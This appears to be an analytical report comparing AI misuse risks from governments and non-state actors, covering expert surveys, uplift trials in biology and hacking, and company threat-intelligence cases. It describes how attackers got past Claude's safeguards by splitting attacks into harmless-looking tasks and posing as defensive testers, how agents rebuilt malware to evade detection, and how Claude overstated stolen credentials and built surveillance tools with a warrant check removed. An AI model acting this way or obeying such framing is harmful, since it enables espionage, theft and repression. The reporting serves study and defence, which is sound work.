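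Misuse by the American government became a practical question in early 2026, when Anthropic's contract negotiations with the Pentagon broke down over autonomous weapons targeting and domestic mass surveillance (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 2026). Within a few months, members of Congress introduced three bills that would have written Anthropic's restrictions into federal law. In July the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a narrower rule barring AI from decisions to launch or detonate nuclear weapons.

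Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also surveyed 111 national security practitioners, 87 per cent of whom worked or had worked for the US government. Fifty-two per cent supported a ban on using AI in mass surveillance, a kind of misuse that only governments and very large companies could carry out on a national scale. This was the least popular of the proposed limits. By comparison, 96 per cent wanted a human to make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

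Withholding a model from the public does not protect against this danger if the government is among the trusted partners. Restricting access may even widen the gap between what officials can do with AI and what citizens, journalists and courts can do to check them. The relevant safeguards are laws, contract terms and companies' willingness to refuse.

### Non-state actors as common ground

American and Chinese specialists who meet to discuss AI have found it easier to agree about terrorists and criminals than about each other. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, and participants from both sides contributed to a collection of essays. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan argues that AI could give small groups capabilities that once required a military organisation. He is most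 concerned about biological weapons.

Chan proposes three forms of cooperation. The two countries could agree on common limits on what models will do, so that attackers cannot switch to the least restrictive one. They could share information about people who have tried to misuse models. They could also set up an emergency channel, in case a non-state group attacks one country and makes the attack appear to come from the other. Because a small group could start a conflict this way, governments have reason to care about non-state actors even if they fear each other more.

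The Chinese contributors broadly agree. Zheng Lefeng calls non-state actors the "most unpredictable and least ignorable variable" in AI security, but doubts that two countries can deal with them on their own. Governments limited the spread of nuclear weapons largely by controlling rare materials, whereas AI models are cheap and easy to copy. Qi Haotian, in a reply to Chan, questions the distinction between state and non-state actors. Models, data, cloud services and skilled people move across borders, and private companies often stand between government regulation and private use. Qi thinks the worst risks arise when a capable tool is used under weak oversight, such as a biological design model used alongside a poorly supervised laboratory.

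Non-state actors are a convenient subject for the two sides because neither has to accuse the other or limit its own AI programme, so none of this shows that non-state actors are the greater danger. Zheng gives nearly the same reason for expecting cooperation against non-state actors to be easier than cooperation on military matters. Amodei is generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI but makes a partial exception for biological weapons, arguing that even dictatorships do not want large bioterrorist attacks.

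Chinese official guidance also emphasizes non-state actors. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under China's internet regulator released in September 2025. Experts from government-linked institutes, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei, contributed to the framework. Its drafters warn that open-source models will make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'", and that extremists and terrorists may use AI systems to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

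Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, which the government had generally supported. For open models, the drafters suggest only stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to others built on it. For weapons, one proposal is to exclude sensitive material from developers' training data.

The framework is not binding, and it covers nearly thirty risks without making clear how the Communist Party ranks them. China's binding AI rules have so far aimed mainly to control politically sensitive content. Chinese regulators see a risk that AI will weaken the party's control of information, while a Western critic might consider it misuse for a government to censor or monitor its citizens with AI. The two countries can therefore agree that terrorists should not have certain capabilities but disagree about what counts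 as misuse by a state.

### Whether lone attackers get too much attention

Some biosecurity specialists think the AI industry has concentrated on lone attackers and neglected states and organised groups. The TIME article *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) describes a 2023 briefing next door to the White House, to which the former UN weapons inspector Rocco Casagrande brought a box of test tubes for officials. A chatbot had helped choose the contents, which could have caused a pandemic if properly assembled.

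Hersman and Nelson argue that a test for one kind of weapon is a poor guide to the others, because making sarin, an improvised explosive or a biological agent that does not spread between people involves different steps from making a contagious virus. They point out that some companies publish results for pandemics but not for chemical or explosive attacks. They also think that companies lack the classified intelligence needed to understand states and organised groups, while governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users. They propose partnerships in which people with security clearances could see both.

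Zhang's survey supports their claim about states, since only one of twelve companies mentioned states as attackers. It gives less support to the claim about lone attackers. Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic all describe skilled or well-resourced actors as well as novices, and Meta refers specifically to cells and groups. However, a company can list several kinds of attacker and still focus most of its testing on one.

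Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, replies that none of these actors has much reason to use AI to make a new biological weapon. He argues that a disturbed individual could more easily buy a rifle. A state with a weapons programme could use anthrax or plague, and a natural strain might be harder to trace than an engineered one. He challenges those who worry about terrorist groups to name one with such ambitions. He adds that an attacker must obtain the right strain, handle it, grow it, store and scale it up, and disperse it. AI might help with the middle steps, but he thinks obtaining the strain and dispersing it remain major obstacles.

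The hard steps in the risk chain are at its two ends, which is a good reason to doubt that advice alone would enable a novice to cause mass casualties. Mauroni's point about motive is less secure, because some groups have attempted biological attacks. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, described non-state actors as having an "unnerving track record" of such attempts, and thought large-scale attacks by states unlikely in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. The lack of known groups with such aims in 2026 is also weak evidence about whether one will form later.

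States can also cause harm by accident. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID, told Axios (*A convergence of biological risks*, 2026) that he worried most about an accidental release, not a government's decision to use a biological weapon. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that the focus on unusual weapons is a mistake, and that the most likely physical misuse of AI is by terrorists and violent individuals planning more effective attacks with ordinary guns and explosives, which already kill thousands of people every year.

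### What experts answer when asked to compare

Few surveys ask experts to compare rulers with dangerous groups directly. The clearest is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which surveyed AI researchers in 2023. A subset of 1,345 rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. "Substantial" or "extreme" concern was chosen by 73 per cent for "authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations" and by 73 per cent for AI "letting dangerous groups make powerful tools", with engineered viruses as the survey's example.

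The question that produced this tie did not separate how likely a scenario was from how bad it would be, so respondents could have thought repression almost certain and engineered viruses unlikely but disastrous. The scenario about rulers concerned control of their own populations, so it does not measure fear of attacks by foreign governments. More of the researchers, 86 per cent, were worried about false information, including deepfakes, than about either of these scenarios.

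*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) allows a rougher comparison. It reports a Delphi study of 272 international experts, held in late 2025, in which participants gave anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers. The experts estimated the harm that each of 24 risks might cause over five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

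| Measure | Weapons and cyberattacks | Power centralisation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Chance of catastrophe if current practices continue (95 per cent interval) | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| Chance of catastrophe with pragmatic precautions | 12% | 11% |
| Experts who put it among their three top concerns | 26.8% | 23.5% |

The differences are small and the intervals overlap heavily, so the experts did not clearly consider one risk worse than the other. The categories also only partly fit the question. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes attacks by states as well as by terrorists and criminals, and a cyberattack that cost $100 billion without killing anyone would count as a catastrophe. "Power centralisation" covers companies and unequal sharing of AI's benefits as well as governments. Saeri and colleagues asked about actors only indirectly,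 by asking what could go wrong.

European experts also worry about concentrated power, often in private hands. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a Delphi study on the future of European AI governance, 55 per cent of the panel named concentration of power as a risk to democratic societies and 46 per cent named disinformation. The panel also named the power of a few major companies as one of the two most important emerging issues in AI governance. The question about risks concerned democracy, so the answers do not show how the panel would have ranked terrorists or foreign armies.

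The survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues is more recent, with responses from April to July 2026, and it gave the most prominence to hostile actors. When practitioners chose the main threats that advanced AI posed to US national security, 72 per cent put "adversarial misuse" in their top three, followed by automated disinformation at 51 per cent. Misuse by the US government was unlikely to rank high, because the question was about threats to the United States and most of the respondents had served its government. The phrase "adversarial misuse" also doesn't specify an adversary and would cover criminal gangs as well as states, although the respondents worried about losing America's technological lead and 54 per cent expected AI to raise the risk of escalation with China.

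The Institute for Security and Technology, the American think tank that ran the survey, reports that 64 per cent of respondents were very or extremely concerned about AI worsening the dangers of biological research with both peaceful and military uses. The figure for chemistry was 41 per cent. Seventy per cent thought that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons development or would do so within two to three years. In their written answers, respondents disagreed about the likely culprit. Some named small non-state actors, which can use AI to gain access they previously lacked, and others named state programmes, which can produce weapons on a large scale.

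## Experiments on who gains most from AI help

Experiments can test some of these opinions. Researchers have measured, mostly in biology, how much AI helps novices and people with doctorates, and developers use the results to help decide whether a model is safe to release. No published trial has measured how much AI helps a large government weapons programme, so conclusions about states must rely on indirect evidence.

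### Whom each kind of test can represent

Zhang describes three main ways of testing for misuse. One is an automated test, in which the model answers questions or carries out computer tasks on its own. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Testers can repeat such a test exactly and compare many models, but nobody plays the attacker. The score measures the help available to someone who asks the right questions and can tell good answers from bad ones, so it is a better guide to what a team of specialists could get from a model than to what a novice could.

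In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from the model. They can judge whether a whole plan would work, and their skills are closer to those of a state laboratory or a well-funded group. But without a comparison group, the exercise shows only how useful the experts thought the model was, and other experts might disagree.

A controlled trial measures uplift directly, but its result applies only to people like the participants who work for about as long. Undergraduates can represent amateur attackers fairly well, and biologists with doctorates can represent a small expert group, but neither resembles an organisation of hundreds of people that works for years.

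### Novices at a computer

The fourfold gain for novices that James Zhang cites comes from a trial by Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, with Oxford, Berkeley and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report the trial in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only internet search. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one longer computer task, with or without AI. People with AI could consult several leading models from 2025. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

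AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. This made them about three and a half times as likely to answer correctly, though they still got most questions wrong. The published figure of 4.16 is higher because it compares their odds with and without AI, and odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5 per cent without AI and 28 per cent with it, while expert virologists without AI scored 22 per cent. Novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. This comparison favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

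On most tests, the best model did better alone than the novices did with AI. In molecular biology, for example, a model working alone scored 49 per cent, while the novices with AI scored 25 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many participants trusted the models too little. If so, novices could gain more by learning to use AI better, even if the models did not improve.

The written tests relied on only ten people, and some participants already had experience evaluating language models, which most amateurs would lack. A few also found test questions online. On one long virology task, AI gave no measurable benefit, perhaps because everyone had received the key scientific paper at the start. This suggests that part of AI's benefit on other tasks came from finding the right information. About 90 per cent of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

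### Novices in a laboratory

High scores on such tests did not show whether a novice could use AI help in a laboratory. Researchers set out to answer this question in the summer of 2025, after OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting in their own specialties. METR (2026) published an account by one of these researchers.

The resulting trial, run by the research organisation Active Site, is the largest of its kind. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people to work with or without AI. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received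 safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions. Both groups could search the internet and watch videos, and the AI group could also use leading models with some safeguards switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, of five tasks in total, compared with five of the 76 without it. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group and 55 per cent of the others succeeded, though that difference could have been due to chance. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from a modest reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

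AI did help people get started and get further before they failed. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong answers when participants had to choose specific materials, and novices could not easily spot the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching.

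The low completion rates make the main result weak evidence that AI has no effect. Experts and forecasters had expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The tasks were also easier than a real project in some ways, since participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one process.

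Other laboratory evidence is more alarming. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute also reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that models were more helpful than experts with doctorates at troubleshooting. Novices' success with AI doesn't by itself show that AI helped, though, because some succeed without it. In Hong and colleagues' trial, more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells.

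A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was based on the view that untrained people often lack skill more than knowledge. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026), also contrasts large gains in digital analysis with small ones in physical work. But the models in the Active Site trial are well over a year old, and AI agents have since beaten the typical expert on some tests of biological design and laboratory automation, so repeating the trial with current models could produce a different result.

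Even a large gain in laboratory skill would not raise the danger by the same factor. Forecasters consulted for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that if a later trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. An attacker also has to want to cause harm, obtain materials and avoid detection, and laboratory skill doesn't help with any of these.

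### Novices and technical people as hackers

AI might help novices more with cyberattacks because these have no laboratory stage. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to test this with people who were not expert hackers. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 people three simulated attacks to carry out between September 2025 and January 2026, each consisting of a chain of tasks. Half of the participants had access to AI.

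On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Novices who finished were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants who finished were 1.4 times as fast. These differences suggest that AI narrows the gap between skill levels, but most of the estimates were not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

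Novices gained most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them enough basic knowledge and motivation to continue, but did not make them much better at every later step. AI could therefore increase the number of people who try to become hackers before it makes many of them good at hacking.

The trial probably underestimates what an attacker could now do with an open-weight model. Half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40 per cent of those people had to ask at least three more times. Someone who had removed a model's safeguards would avoid that delay. The trial also used models from 2025, and newer ones can do much more without a skilled user. By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had solved nearly all the problems in Cybench, a set of security challenges, when given 30 attempts at each. Anthropic concluded that its existing tests could no longer track progress in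 hacking. It reported that the later Claude Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, another recent model, on skills such as turning software flaws into working attacks.

The RAND trial did not cover expert attackers. Automated tests show that models can do work that once needed an expert, but they don't measure how much models speed up a skilled team. A team that already finds unknown flaws might mainly gain speed and volume, while a novice might gain an ability they lacked.

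### Biologists with doctorates

The main public evidence about experts in biology comes from Anthropic's system cards, which report how it tested its models. In one trial for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic divided 20 molecular biologists with doctorates into groups with and without the model and gave them up to 20 hours to design new biological procedures. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but the expert judges did not generally consider any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed.

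In another series of trials, biologists were asked to write full instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus that scientists had already described. Graders checked each plan for 18 possible errors, any one of which would have made the procedure fail.

| Model the biologists used | Days allowed | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 |
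| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 4.3 |

The different time limits make the earlier models hard to compare. The April 2026 trial of Mythos Preview is easier to compare with the Opus 4.6 trial, because participants had the same number of days in both. The 12 participants who used Mythos Preview made fewer errors on average, and their plans were significantly better than those of six biologists with only the internet. But none of the 12 produced a complete plan, and all but two of their plans had at least four critical errors. The model working alone averaged 4.0 errors, so the biologists again seem to have added little to its work.

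Anthropic originally said that an average below 4.5 errors would be an important sign of growing capability. By February, after consulting experts, it had lowered the limit to 1.8 because it thought the stricter figure better reflected the difficulty of carrying out a plan in a laboratory. Mythos Preview would have crossed the old limit. Anthropic made the change before that result, and its reason is plausible, but the change shows how much a finding of "below the threshold" depends on the developer's choice of limit.

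Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists in virology, biosecurity and related fields to try to develop catastrophic attack plans with Mythos Preview. They rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple search) to 4 (rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert could give). The median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. The specialists praised its ability to combine research from several fields, but found that it tended to propose needlessly complicated plans and seldom challenged bad ideas.

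Several of them independently concluded that the model helped most where the user knew least. This fits the hacking trial, where novices gained more, but one specialist warned that people may simply fail to notice errors outside their own field. The conclusion also makes it harder to divide people into novices and experts, since a virologist may be a novice at engineering or computer modelling. A small expert team missing one skill might gain more from AI than a large team that already has someone for every task.

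Novices answered about three and a half times as many hard questions correctly with AI, and the molecular biologists roughly doubled their scores on a design exercise. These gains are not directly comparable, because the tasks and scoring were different and the novices started from almost nothing. A smaller relative gain could matter more for an expert, who may be much closer to being able to carry out an attack.

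### OpenAI's worst-case study of an open-weight model

Most of these trials used hosted models. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it adapted the model to simulate deliberate misuse and tried to estimate the most harm a determined attacker could do with the weights.

On practical biology questions, gpt-oss and the already open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI nearly matched OpenAI's leading closed model. Zhang reports that the best open and closed models were within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance.

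The study represents an attacker, such as a state or a professional team, with the skill and computing power to modify a model. But it measured the model's answers, not what people achieved with them, and the Active Site trial that summer showed how much the two can differ. The comparison is now out of date because developers have since released much stronger open and closed models.

### What Anthropic has said about state programmes

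In February 2026, Anthropic came closest to testing whether its models could help governments. Its policy at the time included a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift moderately-resourced state programs" working on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Zhang's summary was that Anthropic could not confidently rule out such help from Claude Opus 4.6, but the company's own wording was softer. It judged that the model did not cross the threshold, but admitted "a substantial degree of uncertainty" and warned that a clear answer might soon be impossible.

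Part of the uncertainty came from restrictions on access to information, which Anthropic wrote had limited its understanding of the attackers and the capabilities they would need. Its evidence was also mostly about biology. It ran no internal tests for chemical weapons on Opus 4.6, and it left nuclear and radiological testing to a US government agency that shares only general findings with the company. A government might well want help with those weapons more than with a virus.

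By April Anthropic had replaced the phrase about state programmes with its threshold for expert-backed teams seeking novel weapons far deadlier than any past catastrophe. It concluded that Mythos Preview did not meet this threshold. It expected the model to be of limited benefit to groups that could not already develop such weapons, but was unsure how much it might speed up groups with expertise. An established state programme would belong to the second group.

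Anthropic again placed its next major model, Mythos 5, below the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It wrote that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It later placed Mythos 5.1 below the threshold too.

The statement about Mythos 5 is the strongest from any developer here that AI helps people other than novices. It doesn't specify states, and "well-resourced" could describe a wealthy private group. It also concerns a version of the model that ordinary customers cannot use. But an open-weight model of equal ability would offer similar help to anyone who removed its safeguards, and someone who stole the weights of Mythos 5 could remove its safeguards and get similar help too.

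### Why nobody has run a trial on a large state programme

A controlled trial needs many similar participants, some of whom work without AI. Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people in each group, and even that proved too few. A trial of state programmes would have to count each programme as one participant, because a programme's strength lies in how hundreds of people share equipment, money and knowledge. Very few such programmes exist, governments keep them secret, and no researcher could make half of them work without AI for several years.

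Testing individual government scientists would be easier, but would leave out most of what makes a state different. It would also be hard to find a suitable task. Scientists who have already mastered a known procedure would succeed with or without AI, so the measured uplift would be close to zero. A new weapon would be a harder test, but checking whether it worked would mean developing a prohibited weapon. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation spent a week red-teaming Opus 4.6 with Anthropic. This brought in national security experience, but a week of testing cannot show what an organisation would achieve over years.

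### What can be inferred about states

If AI makes a share s of a programme's work k times faster, the whole programme takes (1 − s) + s/k of its original time. Suppose reading, planning and design take 30 per cent of the time and AI makes them five times faster. The programme then takes 76 per cent of its original time. Even if AI did these tasks instantly, it would save no more than 30 per cent, because the laboratory work would take just as long. AI could save more if better designs meant fewer failed experiments, or if it also ran the laboratory equipment.

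A state programme is also more likely than a novice to get the best results from a model. It can employ people who know how to prompt the model, check its answers and build software around it. Automated tests, which exaggerate what novices achieve with a model, may therefore be a better guide to what a state could get from one. They still don't measure uplift, because the state's own experts might have found the same answers without the model.

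A country that lacks a specialist for one hard step in the risk chain could gain more from AI help than China or the United States, which probably have that specialist already and would mainly save time. This supports Anthropic's original choice of "moderately-resourced" programmes as the ones to test for, and it makes a leading power a poor stand-in for states in general.

The inference is stronger for cyberattacks than for weapons. A test on real software resembles an actual attack much more closely than a written plan resembles work with a virus, and a state with enough computing power can run many copies of a model at once. Leading states already have skilled hackers, so they would probably gain more or faster operations rather than a wholly new ability.

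## Recorded misuse by states, criminals and others

Companies that run hosted models can see some of what governments, criminals and individuals do with AI. They investigate suspicious accounts, ban them and publish a selection of cases. There is less evidence of how people use open-weight models, and it comes mainly from research papers, purchasing documents and malware that defenders have captured.

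### Cases from hosted models

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is the most detailed company account and covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws partly on Google's work for hacked organisations, so it includes attackers who used other companies' models. The table lists selected cases from both reports.

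| Actor | Purpose | Recorded effect | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: operators in Changsha | Espionage and research into software flaws | About 50 organisations targeted; student data stolen; several new flaws found in a security product | Anthropic |
| China: local police and state security offices | Monitoring dissidents at home and abroad | Daily reports for officials; ten private citizens named as targets for "control" | Anthropic |
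| Russia: a suspected state espionage group | Spying on Ukraine, European governments and drone makers | More than 20 organisations targeted; hundreds of gigabytes stolen | Anthropic |
| Iran: two units linked to security agencies | Domestic surveillance | Browser extension that harvested identities; 39 opposition accounts picked out | Anthropic |
| North Korea: the hacking group APT45 | Analysing known flaws and testing attack code | A larger stock of attack code; no victims named | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
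| Mali: a consultant working with state intelligence | Intercepting phone traffic | Working platform covering about 25 million SIM cards | Anthropic |
| Criminals: suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Data theft and extortion | More than a terabyte stolen from one company; data on about 200 customers of another | Anthropic |
| Criminals: several groups working together | Mass attack through a previously unknown flaw | Possibly stopped before use | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
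| One French-speaking activist | Exposing political opponents | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets; searchable site of personal data | Anthropic |

Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, and it warns that they are not typical. A count by country would therefore reflect Anthropic's selection as much as the actual amount of misuse from each country.

Governments mostly used AI for things their agencies already did, such as reading foreign officials' email and keeping files on dissidents. Criminals used it to make money. In August 2025, Anthropic described an AI-powered shop for stolen payment cards, a chatbot for romance scams and services that created false identities.

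### The Chinese espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known state case became public in November 2025, when Anthropic announced that a group had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers broke into a few of their targets.

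Human operators chose the targets. They had built a framework that divided each attack into small tasks, most of which looked harmless on their own, and they told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a security firm. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. The operators stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from reconnaissance to attack. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

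The AI sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. Most of its hacking tools were ordinary ones that anybody could download.

Security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no "indicators of compromise", the technical traces, such as internet addresses and malware fingerprints, that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, thought existing defences would probably detect the attackers' freely available tools anyway. Without this detail, outsiders also could not test Anthropic's estimate of how much the AI had done, or its claim that the Chinese state was involved.

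The second part of this complaint is stronger. Attackers change addresses quickly, so a list published two months after the attack would mainly have helped organisations look for past break-ins. But the campaign became a standard example of Chinese misuse of AI, and the case for Chinese sponsorship depended on evidence that only Anthropic and those it briefed had seen.

Anthropic gave more detail in September 2026, listing internet addresses, domains or malware names for many cases. Some of its findings had outside support. Microsoft, for example, had already described one of the Russian group's methods. Anthropic still withheld the countries, institutions and agents involved in biological research.

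If Anthropic is right, the method a suspected state group used in 2025 spread to other attackers in less than a year. The company found similar automated attacks in every class of actor it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Free tools such as PentAGI, an AI system that searches for weaknesses and attacks them, now provide much of what that group had to build.

### A Russian group that rebuilt its malware automatically

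The suspected Russian espionage group in the table shows what AI can add to an already skilled operation. Anthropic says its identification is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

Defenders normally slow such a group by learning to recognise its malware, which forces the group to write new malware. This group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. Getting around this defence used to take the attackers days or weeks of work, but could now take them very little.

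The group also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to its own servers, which offered them malware disguised as something useful. It was particularly interested in Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also stole the development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built.

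These are serious gains for a state, but mostly in speed and volume. Russian spies, for example, stole military secrets long before they had language models.

### Criminals and individuals using the same methods

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals large amounts of data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic found several groups of suspected affiliates using Claude, apparently with separate tools.

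One French-speaking operator used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search their code for passwords and access keys that developers had left in it. Software tested each credential and sent the working ones to a Telegram group. A second system collected access tokens from GitHub, where programmers store code. Most of the operator's confirmed break-ins began with credentials from these two sources.

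Once inside a network, the affiliates often gave the AI a general goal and let it explore, write its own programs and keep trying. Many did not understand the systems they were attacking. One break-in went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. The affiliates also stole victims' AI access keys and used them for further attacks, so the victims paid for the computing and appeared to be responsible.

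The data stolen from one technology provider included hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records. At an airline, the thieves reached systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. These crimes match or exceed the state espionage cases in the same report by volume and number of victims. A drone design or a ministry's correspondence may matter more than a million card numbers, but the people whose data was stolen would have little reason to fear spies more than criminals.

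A French-speaking activist, working alone, ran a month-long hacking campaign using AI accessed entirely through stolen keys. With Claude's help, the activist found and exploited a previously undocumented weakness in WordPress, a popular website system, and created administrator accounts on at least four victims' sites. They also took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, from a campaign-management platform. Finally, the activist built a search engine on the dark web where anyone could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement.

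Anthropic concludes that state and non-state attackers now differ mainly in intent rather than sophistication. Google's analysts have warned of a similar change, according to *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026). The claim is convincing for attacks in which labour was the main obstacle. But Anthropic also writes that none of the operations depended on a wholly new technique, and that most relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. The cases don't show that criminals can now match a leading state's most difficult operations, which are the least likely to appear in a company's report.

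In February 2026, Google's analysts had seen no breakthrough among state hackers or propagandists, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*. In May, they reported the first case in which they believed a criminal had used AI to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw. The attack code bypassed two-factor authentication in a widely used administration tool. It contained long explanatory comments and an invented severity score, both typical of language model output.

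*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an attack that Google reported in November and believed was the first AI had carried out without human help at any stage. When a software company repaired a flaw, AI agents compared the old and new code, identified the flaw, wrote an attack and used it on organisations that had not yet installed the repair. Data on the attackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Google identified the attackers as Russian speakers from comments in their code, but named no group or government.

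Ordinary fraud may reach more people than any of these attacks. Anthropic found that an app studio in China had used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps that promised users real people. The personas talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Anthropic describes the studio as a business and reports no link to the Chinese government.

### Surveillance by governments

State misuse differs most from other misuse in surveillance, where states use AI to do the work of analysts and programmers. Anthropic describes a Chinese operation that compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Taiwanese Christians and members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. One operator did work that had probably required a team before. The templates for the files covered each person's scandals and anything else that officials could use as leverage.

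Another operator, probably a contractor for Chinese state security, tried to recruit informants among people in Syria with access to Uyghur military units. The operator knew no Arabic and used Claude to write messages in the local dialect and translate the replies. Claude also played an Arabic-speaking expert and criticised the operator's approach. It refused several requests, including one for help with covert interrogation.

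The operator looked for people with money problems or with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. A criminal with the same model could have written the same messages, but only the Chinese state could make credible threats or promises about those relatives.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that AI has made state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that none of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models. Lower costs still matter because cheap AI lets a government with few analysts watch many more people.

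The Malian platform is the clearest example. A single consultant used Claude to build software that collects call records, text messages and voice calls from all three of Mali's mobile networks. It can identify people by voice when they change SIM cards and flag those who use encryption. The consultant had Claude remove the warrant requirement from the part that compiles a file on any phone number. Mali is not a leading AI power, and its intelligence service probably gained more capability from this than Russia's did from faster malware.

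### Propaganda with and without an audience

Propaganda cases are easier to compare because Anthropic rated most of them on the Breakout Scale. The scale runs from Category One, where the material stayed in one community on one platform, to Category Six, the widest spread.

| Operation | Who ran it | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Radio in the Central African Republic | A Russian speaker linked to a state influence organisation | Four |
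| Iranian "cognitive warfare" | People working for three state propaganda bodies | Three |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | A person linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Three |
| False news in Bangladesh | One supporter of an opposition party | Three |
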